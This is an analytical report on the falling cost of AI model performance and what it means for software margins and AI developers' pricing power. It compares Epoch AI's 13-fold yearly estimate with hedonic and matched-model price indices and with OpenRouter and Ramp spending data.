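# What a 47% quarterly fall in the cost of AI performance means for the software market

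## TechSpot's argument and the software business it concerns

Many companies now sell software that uses an AI model, and most of them pay another company each time the model produces an answer. The price of an answer of a given quality has dropped steeply since 2023. Skye Jacobs argued in TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (1 October 2026) that this price is falling fast enough to reshape the software market.

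Jacobs was reporting on a study from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the cost and abilities of AI models. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. After four quarters at that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains, which gives the study's other headline figure, a 13-fold fall per year. "Level of performance" here means a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models. TechSpot focuses on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on it in January 2025 at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Roughly 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

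TechSpot says more capable models could become affordable for everyday use by companies that build or buy AI systems, and AI developers could find it harder to keep their pricing power, meaning the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers. Both consequences mainly concern the market for AI models. The headline, however, refers to "the entire software market", which the opening paragraph narrows to "the advanced software market". Extending the argument to either market requires explaining how a cheaper model changes what an accounting package costs, or who profits from selling it, and Jacobs mostly asserts this connection rather than arguing for it.

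Jacobs notes that Epoch AI did not measure the average price of every AI product or task, and that costs fell differently across kinds of work. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, costs barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Other writers covering the same study disagreed about who should worry. In *The price of AI is crashing*, published on the hardware site Tom's Hardware on 30 September, Martindale (2026) argued that loyalty to one vendor and subscription schemes have limited appeal for buyers when prices can fall this fast. At Epoch AI's rate, a customer who fixed a price for a year would end the year paying about 13 times what the same performance then cost elsewhere. The headline of the French site Developpez.com's story, *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite*, ends with the threat to the AI sector's margins. In *The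 Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) saw some comfort for the leading developers. Their rivals include open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, but Tabarrok thinks that threat is smaller than it looks because the leading developers' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The two readings can both be right, because a developer that keeps its customers by cutting prices still loses pricing power.

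### How software earned its high margins

*Something Is Changing in the Unit Economics of Software* (Nicolo, 2026) describes the older software business as one in which a company built a product once and could supply it to a million users for roughly what it cost to supply one. Writing the program was the expensive part, and each additional customer added only a little hosting, some bandwidth and a payment fee.

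The usual measure of this advantage is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and costs $5 to serve yields a gross margin of 75%. Nicolo gives 75–85% as the traditional range for software. NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), a dataset compiled by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, reports 71.7% for 309 American system and application software companies, against 37.8% for the whole market. Gross margin does not deduct research and development, which takes 16% of software companies' sales in the same data, or selling and administration, which take 24%.

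High gross margins shaped how the industry sold software. Under software as a service, or SaaS, customers rent access over the internet, usually at a flat monthly fee for each user, or "seat". Because serving a customer cost so little, a seller could spend heavily to win one and then allow unlimited use. In June 2026, Asia Times compared this to a buffet with free refills. It also said that software companies effectively had gross margins of 100%, which is an overstatement, since direct costs take 28% of sales in Damodaran's data, but few of those costs rose each time someone used the software.

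### What an AI request adds

An AI feature changes that. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, as opposed to training, the one-off work of building the model. Suppliers bill inference by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for programmers, says users of its Copilot coding assistant pay for input tokens (text sent to the model), output tokens (text the model generates) and cached tokens (material the model stores or reuses), each at a rate that depends on the model.

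Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported in September that OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model for routine work. GPT-6 Sol, for harder jobs such as coding, cost $2 and $10. Nicolo contrasts a casual user who makes five calls to a model with a heavy user who makes a hundred. If those are daily totals, each call sends 3,000 tokens (a few pages of text) and gets 500 back, and a month has 22 working days, the software company's monthly bill for each user is as follows.

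| Model | One request | Casual user, per month | Heavy user, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00055 | $0.06 | $1.21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.011 | $1.21 | $24.20 |

On a $20 subscription, a heavy user of Sol loses the company money even before its other expenses. A casual user of Luna costs it almost nothing, as software users used to. The user's habits and the choice of model each change the bill 20-fold, but the company controls only the choice of model. Nicolo sees this as a conflict software founders did not face before, because a cheaper model protects the margin but may lose users to a competitor with a better one. Many companies respond by sending routine requests to small models and only the hard ones to the most capable models.

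AI agents work through long tasks in many steps, which widens the gap in what different users cost to serve. Each step is another call to the model, often with much of the earlier text sent again. When GitHub announced that Copilot would move to usage-based billing, it said a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference in the cost of serving them.

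### Who buys from whom

A software company that pays such bills is near the end of a long supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divided it into five layers in 2025. The first is chips, where Nvidia had more than 90% of the market and gross margins above 70%. The second is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held nearly three-quarters of the market. The third is training data, which is used to train the fourth, general-purpose models. More than 300 of these models existed, but a handful of firms made the leading ones. The fifth layer is applications for users.

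Money flows in the opposite direction, starting with the customer, who pays the software company, usually by subscription. The software company pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic by the token, or rents cloud hardware and runs an open-weight model itself. The developer pays for computing capacity, and much of that money goes to the chip maker. When costs fall at one point in the chain, any seller with enough market power can keep the saving instead of passing it on.

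Asia Times compares software companies to oil refineries in the 1970s, which did not control the price of their raw material and had little power to pass increases on. The comparison describes this dependence well but fits the choice of supplier less well, because refineries could not switch to crude at a twentieth of the price for their easier jobs. The same essay describes software companies doing almost exactly that with cheap Chinese models.

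Some companies operate in several layers at once. Google sells cloud computing, models and applications, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to people who might otherwise buy a software company's product. Prices also may not cover sellers' costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money and that competition had pushed both to price aggressively. It added that Microsoft reportedly supplied OpenAI with computing power at below-market rates. Low prices may therefore be partly due to investors' money rather than better technology.

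### Running software and writing software

The claim that AI features inside software are getting cheaper to run often appears alongside the claim that AI makes software cheaper to write. *The SaaS Reset* (2026) opens with an unqualified version of the second claim, attributed to the chief executive of the payments company Klarna: "The cost of creating software is going down to zero."

Inference for customers is a direct cost and lowers gross margin, while programmers' pay mostly counts as research and development, which gross margin excludes. Epoch AI's figure applies directly to inference but only loosely to programming, where the amount of work the model can do matters most. Suppose a programmer costs $10,000 a month and uses $200 worth of tokens. A 13-fold fall in the token price saves about $185 a month. A model that lets the same programmer do twice the work is worth thousands of dollars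 a month, even at the old token price.

Cheaper inference and cheaper programming also affect existing software companies differently. Cheaper inference lowers the bills of a company that already sells AI features. Cheaper programming lowers its costs too, but it does the same for every competitor, and for customers who might write their own replacement. That prospect drove much of the fall in software shares early in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that investors expected businesses to ask an AI model to do the task directly, or ask a coding agent to write custom software, and either way to stop buying from companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow. Both routes depend first on what AI can do. Asia Times similarly says that the first pressure on SaaS came from AI's abilities and the second comes from its cost.

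The cost of writing software may not fall to zero in any sense that matters to buyers. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, puts writing code at 10% of the job and maintenance, scaling and debugging at the other 90%, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. AI is also moving into that 90%. Franzen lists code review and debugging among the jobs OpenAI intends GPT-6 Sol to do. Still, a company that replaces its payroll software with its own needs someone to keep it secure, reliable and open to audit for years, even if the first version is cheap.

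### The argument in five premises

TechSpot's argument is about running costs and depends on several steps that the article does not state explicitly. This report reconstructs those steps below.

1. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year.
2. Model developers must pass the fall on to the companies that buy from them.
3. Software companies' AI bills therefore fall for each unit of work that their products do.
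4. The saving is large enough to change software companies' margins or their prices.
5. Tasks that were too costly to automate become products worth selling.

The 13-fold fall is the only premise that a published estimate directly supports, but Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

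The loss of pricing power that TechSpot describes means developers have to pass the fall in cost on to buyers. The usual reason for expecting this is competition. IMD, the Swiss business school, argues that once a buyer can run an equally capable open-weight model on its own hardware, no vendor can charge much for that capability. If that is wrong and developers keep the saving, capable models will not become affordable, so TechSpot's two consequences, lost pricing power and affordable models, largely depend on each other.

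Falling prices lower a software company's AI bill only if the company keeps buying roughly the same performance in roughly the same quantity. A company that moves to the newest model each time one appears, or uses an agent that makes fifty calls where a chatbot made one, can pay more even while every listed price falls.

Whether the saving then matters depends on the size of the original bill. If the full 13-fold fall applied to the users in the table, the heavy user of Sol would go from $24.20 a month to $1.86, and a subscription that lost money would become very profitable. The casual user of Luna would go from six cents to half a cent, too small a saving to change anyone's pricing. A claim about the entire software market holds only if much of that market resembles the heavy user, or comes to resemble it as companies add more AI to their products.

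New products could appear even if margins on existing ones don't change. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 CatalystNeuro essay by Benjamin Dichter, points out that much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, needs only a good-enough model applied many thousands of times. Searching 100,000 papers costs $30,000 at $0.30 a paper, which few people would pay, but $40 at $0.0004 a paper.

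## What the 47% figure measures, and why other price indices fall more slowly

TechSpot's argument starts from a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI performance. Other researchers measured AI prices over much the same period and found yearly falls of between 7% and about 90%. Most used the same kind of posted prices but held different things fixed when comparing one month with another. A software company's bill can follow any of these measures, depending on how the company buys AI.

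### How the estimate works

Roodman, working with Emberson at Epoch AI, measured the fixed-performance cost, which is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score on a given date. An earlier, simpler estimate from Epoch AI illustrates the idea. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. GPT-4 Turbo did better for $15 that November. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4's score for $0.50, and two months later Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it for $0.13. By December, the cheapest model that scored at least as well as GPT-4 was Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12. A buyer who needed only GPT-4's performance on science questions could by then have switched models and paid about a three-hundredth of the original price.

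The trend for that score was a 40-fold fall in price per year. For other scores on the estimate's six benchmarks, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025. The fastest falls came in the last year of that period, so Epoch AI was unsure they would persist.

A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens an answer takes. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per question, because it writes out long working before it answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the price per question instead, and describes its method as taking the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

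In practice that means choosing a benchmark and a score, say 75% on GPQA Diamond, and listing every combination of model, reasoning setting (how much reasoning the model does before answering) and token budget (the most text it may produce) available at a given date. The researcher throws out the combinations that score below 75% and records the cost per question of the cheapest one left. Repeating this for later dates gives an estimate of how fast that lowest cost falls. Roodman and Bye say the study covers five benchmarks over three years, with coarser evidence that the same pace goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

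A 47% quarterly fall compounds to a 13-fold fall over a year, because 0.53 to the fourth power is about 0.079. At that rate, the cost halves about every 3.3 months.

Percentages are an awkward way to compare falls this large, because 92% and 99% a year look similar but mean 13-fold and 100-fold. Economists often use the log rate instead, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a price falls in a year. A 13-fold fall has a log rate of about 2.5, and a price with twice the log rate halves in half the time. The study's comparisons with other technologies appear to use the same scale. TechSpot reports that lithium battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log rate of 0.14 per year. Dividing 2.5 by 0.14 gives about 18, which matches the reported claim that AI has become cheaper about 18 times as fast as batteries did.

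The method tends to show falling costs because a new model can lower the minimum cost but can't raise it. The series rises only if a supplier raises a price or withdraws a model. Tracking the minimum suits a buyer who always takes the cheapest adequate option, but other buyers will see a smaller fall.

### The spread around the average

Roodman and Bye put the fall in cost at 39–43% per quarter for game-based puzzles, or 7- to 10-fold a year, and 50–52% for mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but none tests programming directly, which is a large gap for anyone applying the figure to software. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers buy access to many companies' models,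 classifies by use.

*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a separate estimate for coding. One of its two benchmarks, WeirdML, consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 on this test, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B later reached the same score for about $0.0014. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall per year. That is much faster than the 2026 average, but the estimate comes from narrow tests and mostly from an earlier period.

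How fast the cost of a score fell depended more on how long ago a model had first reached it than on the subject tested. When some model first reaches a given score, the cost of that score falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye describe this as half as fast, which is true of the percentages, but in log terms the later rate is about a third of the earlier one. They suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

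This slowdown affects software already on sale. A feature that has worked well since 2024, such as summarizing a meeting, needs only the performance of a 2024 model, so its cost should now be falling closer to 4.7-fold a year than 13-fold. That is still a 79% annual fall, but the steepest declines have already happened.

The cost also falls unevenly from quarter to quarter. Because of the FrontierMath plateau between 2025 and 2026, a buyer who needed that level of mathematics would have saved little by waiting for much of that period, then a great deal within a few months in mid-2026. A company setting next year's subscription price would want to know when the next price drop will come, and an average rate is a poor guide to that.

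In the GPQA Diamond example, the cost per question fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in 18 months, which is also much faster than the average. The unrounded figures give a 725-fold fall, whereas 47% per quarter would have given about 45-fold. The example's annual rate is roughly 80-fold, close to the rate for a newly reached score. Part of the saving may come from shorter answers. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a later model than the one in the example, and at that price $0.0004 buys 800 tokens, about a page of text.

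The example probably names the wrong starting model too. Roodman and Bye say OpenAI released "o3" on 31 January 2025, but that was the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model. The full o3 followed in April. Zhu's price records fit this reading, because o3-mini first appears in them in February 2025. If the $0.30 did belong to the full o3, the 725-fold fall took about 15 months and was even faster. The 47% average depends on the whole dataset, so one wrong label would change it little.

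### What made AI cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes in *The Price of Progress*. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark with the cheapest provider at the time. The three benchmarks were a set of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in software projects.

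The paper estimates how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. It finds that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The result for SWE-bench Verified looked similar but was much less certain, because it came from only 21 prices for 19 models, compared with 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond. When every model was included, the yearly factor was almost half as large. The paper suggests this is because many developers were prioritizing other goals, such as speed, over low-cost performance on these tests.

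Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone to find how much of the price fall came from better technology. Competition among hosts should already keep these models' prices close to cost, so a fall should reflect lower costs and not thinner profits. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined as anything that lets a model do the same task with less computation. Examples include distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token.

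On a log scale, the 3-fold fall from better algorithms accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the total 5- to 10-fold fall. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition make up the rest. Closed models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond suddenly became cheaper with no matching drop among open-weight models, which is a sign of competition. This split is reliable only if open-weight hosts charge close to cost. It matters for how long prices can keep falling, because algorithms can keep improving after competition has removed sellers' markups.

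Gundlach and colleagues also found that costs fell fastest at high scores, dropping 31-fold a year in their top band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. This fits Roodman and Bye's slowdown with age, since models reached most of the low scores long ago. For a company with an easy, well-established task, 1.7-fold a year may be a better estimate than either average.

The paper's overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold is far below the upper end of Epoch AI's per-token figures from 2025. The paper gives three reasons for the difference: it counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leaves out the early market of 2023, and has nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Its estimate is much closer to the 2026 figure of 13-fold. The remaining gap may be partly because the paper's data end before the sharp falls of mid-2026, and partly because the newer study searched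 more widely for cheap settings.

### Two ways to build a price index

All of these estimates measure the lowest cost of reaching a given test score. A statistics office instead needs one number for a whole market. It usually uses a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each existing product from month to month and averages the changes. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software this way in its consumer price index.

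A hedonic index also accounts for quality. It uses a regression to estimate how much more a better product costs at a given time, then calculates how prices changed for the same quality. A hypothetical market with two models in January and four in December shows how much the methods' results can differ.

| Model | Quality rating | January price | December price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | $1 | $1 |
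| Birch | 3 | $4 | $4 |
| Cedar | 3 | not yet on sale | $1 |
| Elm | 5 | not yet on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index compares the prices of Ash and Birch with their own earlier prices, so it shows no change. Cedar and Elm have no earlier prices, so they don't count until the following month. The fixed-performance cost at a rating of 3 falls 75%, from Birch's $4 to Cedar's $1.

The hedonic regression uses all six prices and estimates that, within a month, each extra rating point goes with a price about 1.5 times as high. The geometric average price is $2 in both months, while the average rating rises from 2 to 3. Buyers get one more point for the same average price, so the index falls by a factor of about 1.5, or 34%.

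That is less than 75% because the regression still includes Ash and Birch, although nobody with a free choice would pay $4 for Birch when Cedar costs $1. Without Ash and Birch, the same regression would give a 75% fall. A hedonic index that gives every listing equal weight therefore falls more slowly when a market is full of old models that few people should buy.

### What the price indices show

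Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, built both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. To measure quality, he combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability rating for each model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 in logs.

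As in the invented market, the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models at similar prices. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs. Half of the quality-adjusted fall came in two months, February and September 2025. The new models behind those drops included the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and nano in September. In both months, changes in the prices of existing models moved the index by no more than 0.2%.

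From January to July 2026 the hedonic index rose by 0.05 in logs, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28, so a small fall or a larger rise would also fit the data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GPQA Diamond example. The index may have missed GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out at about the time the window closes, because a new model may not appear in Zhu's records until a month after its launch.

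A price index that averages over many models will generally fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest adequate model, but that explains only part of the gap between 40% and 92%. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability bar. That price fell 1.6-fold a year (0.46 in logs) with the bar at the median for January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year (0.84 in logs) with the bar at the 75th percentile. Both declines are far smaller than 13-fold, even though both measures follow the cheapest model above the bar.

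One likely reason is that Zhu's prices are per token. If a newer model reaches the same score with a shorter answer, the cost per question falls but the price per token may not. The required level of performance probably matters too. The median model of January 2025 was already well behind the best, and Zhu's 1.6-fold fall is close to the 1.7-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for low scores.

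How the models are weighted matters at least as much. The main indices count a little-used model as heavily as a popular one, because public records don't show what buyers spend on each model over the whole period. Zhu compared the two approaches for 56 models with usage records in 2025. The hedonic index for this group fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights (1.94 in logs) and about 22-fold when he weighted each model by the tokens it processed (3.07 in logs). The second rate is faster than Roodman's average. The group is small and comes from one marketplace, so the exact number means little. Still, the gap suggests that buyers there favored the models that offered the best value, and that equal weights understate the fall they experienced.

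Zhang and colleagues used weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 and found a faster fall than Zhu's main estimate. Their hedonic index, which weights models by tokens and adjusts for capability, speed and several other features, fell by 71% a year. Their matched-model index fell by 14% with equal weights. With token weights it rose by about 11%, because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. Posted prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations.

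OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, and they don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. The 71% rate therefore applies to the buyers who can switch most easily. Even among them, the average price paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because many used the progress to get better models instead of lowering their bills.

Zhu's paper also cites an index from the OECD, a research body of mostly rich countries. The index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year. It covers text models and other kinds of AI, such as image generators, and ends just as the period Zhu studies begins, so the similar rates could be a coincidence.

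### How far benchmarks can be trusted

Every quality adjustment here depends on benchmark scores, and some scores may be inflated. If a test's questions leak into the text used to train a model, the model can score well without being equally good at new questions. Researchers call this contamination. Zhu looked for it by checking whether models released in different years did better or worse on a benchmark than their overall capability would predict. He could test nine of the ten benchmarks that tie his capability scale together over time, and six showed such differences. Contamination could produce that pattern, but so could other changes between one year's models and the next.

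Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the price index a good deal. The size of the change depends on how the calculation handles errors in the capability ratings, which are estimates. Zhu tried three methods, which gave yearly falls of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.89 in logs with all ten benchmarks, and 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38 without the six.

The reason is that the index depends on how much a given improvement is worth, as well as on which model is better. Models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations over the period in either version. But under one of the three methods, a model one standard deviation more capable cost 2.7 times as much with the full set of benchmarks and only 1.6 times as much without the suspect ones. Without those benchmarks, the same improvement therefore counts for less, and the adjusted price falls less. Nobody knows which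 version is right, so the range from 0.34 to 0.89, or 29% to 59% a year, is a better summary than the single figure of 40%.

Contamination would affect the fixed-performance cost too. A small, cheap model that saw many of the GPQA Diamond questions in training may reach 75% while being worse at science than the expensive model it appears to replace. The cost of the score would then have fallen further than the cost of the ability it is supposed to measure. Zhu's audit doesn't show how much this effect inflates the 13-fold figure.

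### The cost of a completed task

A correct answer to an exam question is only a stand-in for the work a company wants from AI, such as a correctly processed insurance claim. Processing the claim may take several attempts, other software and a person to check the result. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, a reader named Mira argued that the cost of such work includes retries and human approval, and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems plausible for work that needs a person's approval. If the model costs $1 per claim and the reviewer costs $4, a 13-fold fall in the price of the model cuts the total by 18%, from $5 to about $4.08.

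There is little evidence on how fast this broader cost has fallen. Zhu attempted a narrower measure by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. This measure leaves out human checking. Depending on the version of the index, the central estimate was an annual change in logs of +0.31, +0.79 or −0.48, and every interval included zero, so the results don't establish a rise or a fall. Zhu has withdrawn a firmer result that appeared in the first version of the paper.

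The token counts are the weak point. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score in Emberson and Roodman's data. The result therefore can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure, which leaves a gap in the first premise because software companies sell completed tasks.

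### The rates on a common scale

The table shows each estimate converted to a percentage, a multiple and a log rate per year. The figures are falls unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | Period | Fall per year | Multiple | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman: cheapest route to a score, average | 2023 to mid-2026 | 92% | 13 | 2.5 |
| Same study, score just reached | 2023 to mid-2026 | 99% | 75 | 4.3 |
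| Same study, two years later | 2023 to mid-2026 | 79% | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI: cheapest price per token for a score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 89–99.9% | 9–900 | 2.2–6.8 |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | about two years from mid-2023 | 98% | 64 | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues: cost of a score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% | 5–10 | 1.6–2.3 |
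| Same study, lowest and highest GPQA Diamond bands | April 2024 to November 2025 | 41–97% | 1.7–31 | 0.5–3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues: hedonic, weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| Same study, matched-model, equal weights | February 2024 to October 2026 | 14% | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Same study, matched-model, weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | 11% rise | 1.1 rise | 0.10 rise |
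| OECD: quality-adjusted index | March 2023 to January 2025 | 58% | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Zhu: hedonic, main estimate | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Same study, hedonic, range across methods | January 2025 to July 2026 | 29–59% | 1.4–2.4 | 0.34–0.89 |
| Same study, cheapest model above a capability bar | January 2025 to July 2026 | 37–57% | 1.6–2.3 | 0.46–0.84 |
| Same study, hedonic, 56 models weighted by tokens | 2025 | 95% | 22 | 3.07 |
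| Same study, matched-model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Most of these estimates can be true together, because no two of them measure quite the same thing over the same months. Existing models kept nearly the same prices, new models offered more for the money, and the best offers improved much faster than the average listing. The estimates also vary because they cover different periods, use tasks of different difficulty, and measure price per token or per question.

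All of these measures also use posted prices or something close to them, so they omit the discounts that large customers negotiate and don't adjust for developers selling below cost. The premise therefore holds in a limited form. The lowest posted cost of reaching a benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year on average, but much more slowly for older levels of performance.

### Which rate a software company faces

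Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on AI for one feature, its workload stays the same for a year, and it switches to a cheaper adequate model whenever one appears. If the feature needs a typical level of performance, Roodman's average implies a monthly bill of about $790 after a year. If the feature needs only what models could do two years ago, the bill would be about $2,100. At the 1.7-fold rate for low GPQA Diamond scores, it would be about $5,900.

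A company that stays with its existing model pays close to what it paid before. Zhu's matched-model index implies a bill of about $9,300. Zhang and colleagues' indices imply $8,600 with equal weights, or $11,100 if the company uses the popular models whose prices rose. The hedonic rates don't correspond to either company's bill. They are more useful to someone tracking prices across the market, such as a statistician measuring inflation.

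Moving to a cheaper model costs money. The company has to run its own tests, because a model that matches the old one on GPQA Diamond may be worse at reading invoices. It may also have to rewrite its instructions to the model or check the output again for legal reasons. A month of an engineer's work is easy to justify if it could remove most of a $10,000 monthly bill, but it would never pay for itself on a bill of $100 a month. Companies that use little AI therefore have good reason to keep their old model, and they see almost none of the 13-fold fall.

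But they can't do so forever. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a model version after about 16 months, by which time it has lost nearly all of its share of revenue on OpenRouter. The company then has to switch, and can either take the successor, which performs better at a similar price, or look for a cheaper model that does the old job equally well. Only the cheaper model lowers its bill.

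## Whether AI developers can keep their prices up

Companies can save money by switching models only if a developer is willing to sell them one cheaply. TechSpot expects developers to have little choice but to do so, because they are losing pricing power, the ability to charge well above cost without losing customers. The evidence from 2026 strongly supports this for any single model, but less strongly for the leading developers, which can replace a model that is losing pricing power with a better one.

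Prices can fall without reducing a developer's gross margin. Suppose a developer's cost of producing an answer drops from 10 cents to 1 cent, and its price drops from 40 cents to 4 cents. Buyers pay a tenth of what they did before, but the developer's gross margin is still 75%. A fall in price is therefore enough for Premise 2 but not for TechSpot's claim about pricing power, which also requires the gross margin to shrink.

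In standard economic theory, a seller earns the most when its margin equals one divided by the percentage of sales it would lose by raising its price 1%. If it would lose 1.4% of sales, the best margin is about 71%. If it would lose 5%, the best margin is 20%. A close substitute means more customers leave when the price rises, so it pushes margins down even when the seller's costs stay the same.

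### How quickly a lead fades

Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's weekly revenue on OpenRouter from its posted prices and the tokens it processed. They followed 62 frontier models, defined as those in the top tenth for capability at launch, and measured from four weeks after launch to give buyers time to adopt them. Twelve weeks after that starting point, the median model had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and about 96% after a year.

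OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a typical course. Its share of revenue rose to 18%, then fell in steps as rivals appeared, and was under 1% a year after launch. The models didn't get worse, since their parameters never changed, and their prices seldom moved. But each of the four flagship models that the paper examines closely faced at least 48 rival releases of similar or better capability over its life, more than one every two weeks.

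The paper estimates who gained the lost share by using older models with unchanged prices as a yardstick. Their appeal should be constant, so a drop in their combined share shows how much more attractive the alternatives have become. By this measure, newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely they are assumed to compete with the old one, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none. The four-fifths estimate is fairly robust, staying between 76% and 90% when the minimum time on sale for yardstick models is set anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks. It drops to 53% when the minimum is a year, but few models are then left for comparison.

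Price cuts could slow this decline only if they were very large. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's share about 15-fold, and that the frontier advances by roughly one standard deviation a year. Their estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price vary widely, but even the strongest implies that a model one standard deviation behind would have to cost about a quarter as much to win the same share. A developer would need a cut on that scale to keep a year-old flagship popular. Most developers instead leave the price unchanged and accept the loss of customers.

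This explains why list prices of existing models fall so slowly. Developers that hold prices steady lose customers, so their steady prices don't meet the definition of pricing power. Market growth offset much of this loss. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about 12-fold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had near the start. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the model's earnings would have fallen by 67–78%.

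How quickly a frontier model loses its share of use also depends on what buyers use it for. In programming, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play that takes about seven months, and in translation the paper finds no decline over the first year. Large companies with contracts and tested systems probably move more slowly than OpenRouter's customers. Still, Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That figure includes Anthropic's large customers, and it too implies that a model earns most of its money early.

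### What businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic

The effective price, which is what customers pay on average after discounts and their choice of model, reflects some changes in customers' costs that list prices don't. Ramp, whose software manages corporate spending, calculates the effective price from what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that this price had fallen about 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 per million tokens to $0.68. Frontier models' share of usage had dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

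The decline continued. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported on 22 October that Ramp's index was 48% below its peak. A broader index from the data company Silicon Data, which also reflects customers switching to lower-priced models, had fallen 54% since late May.

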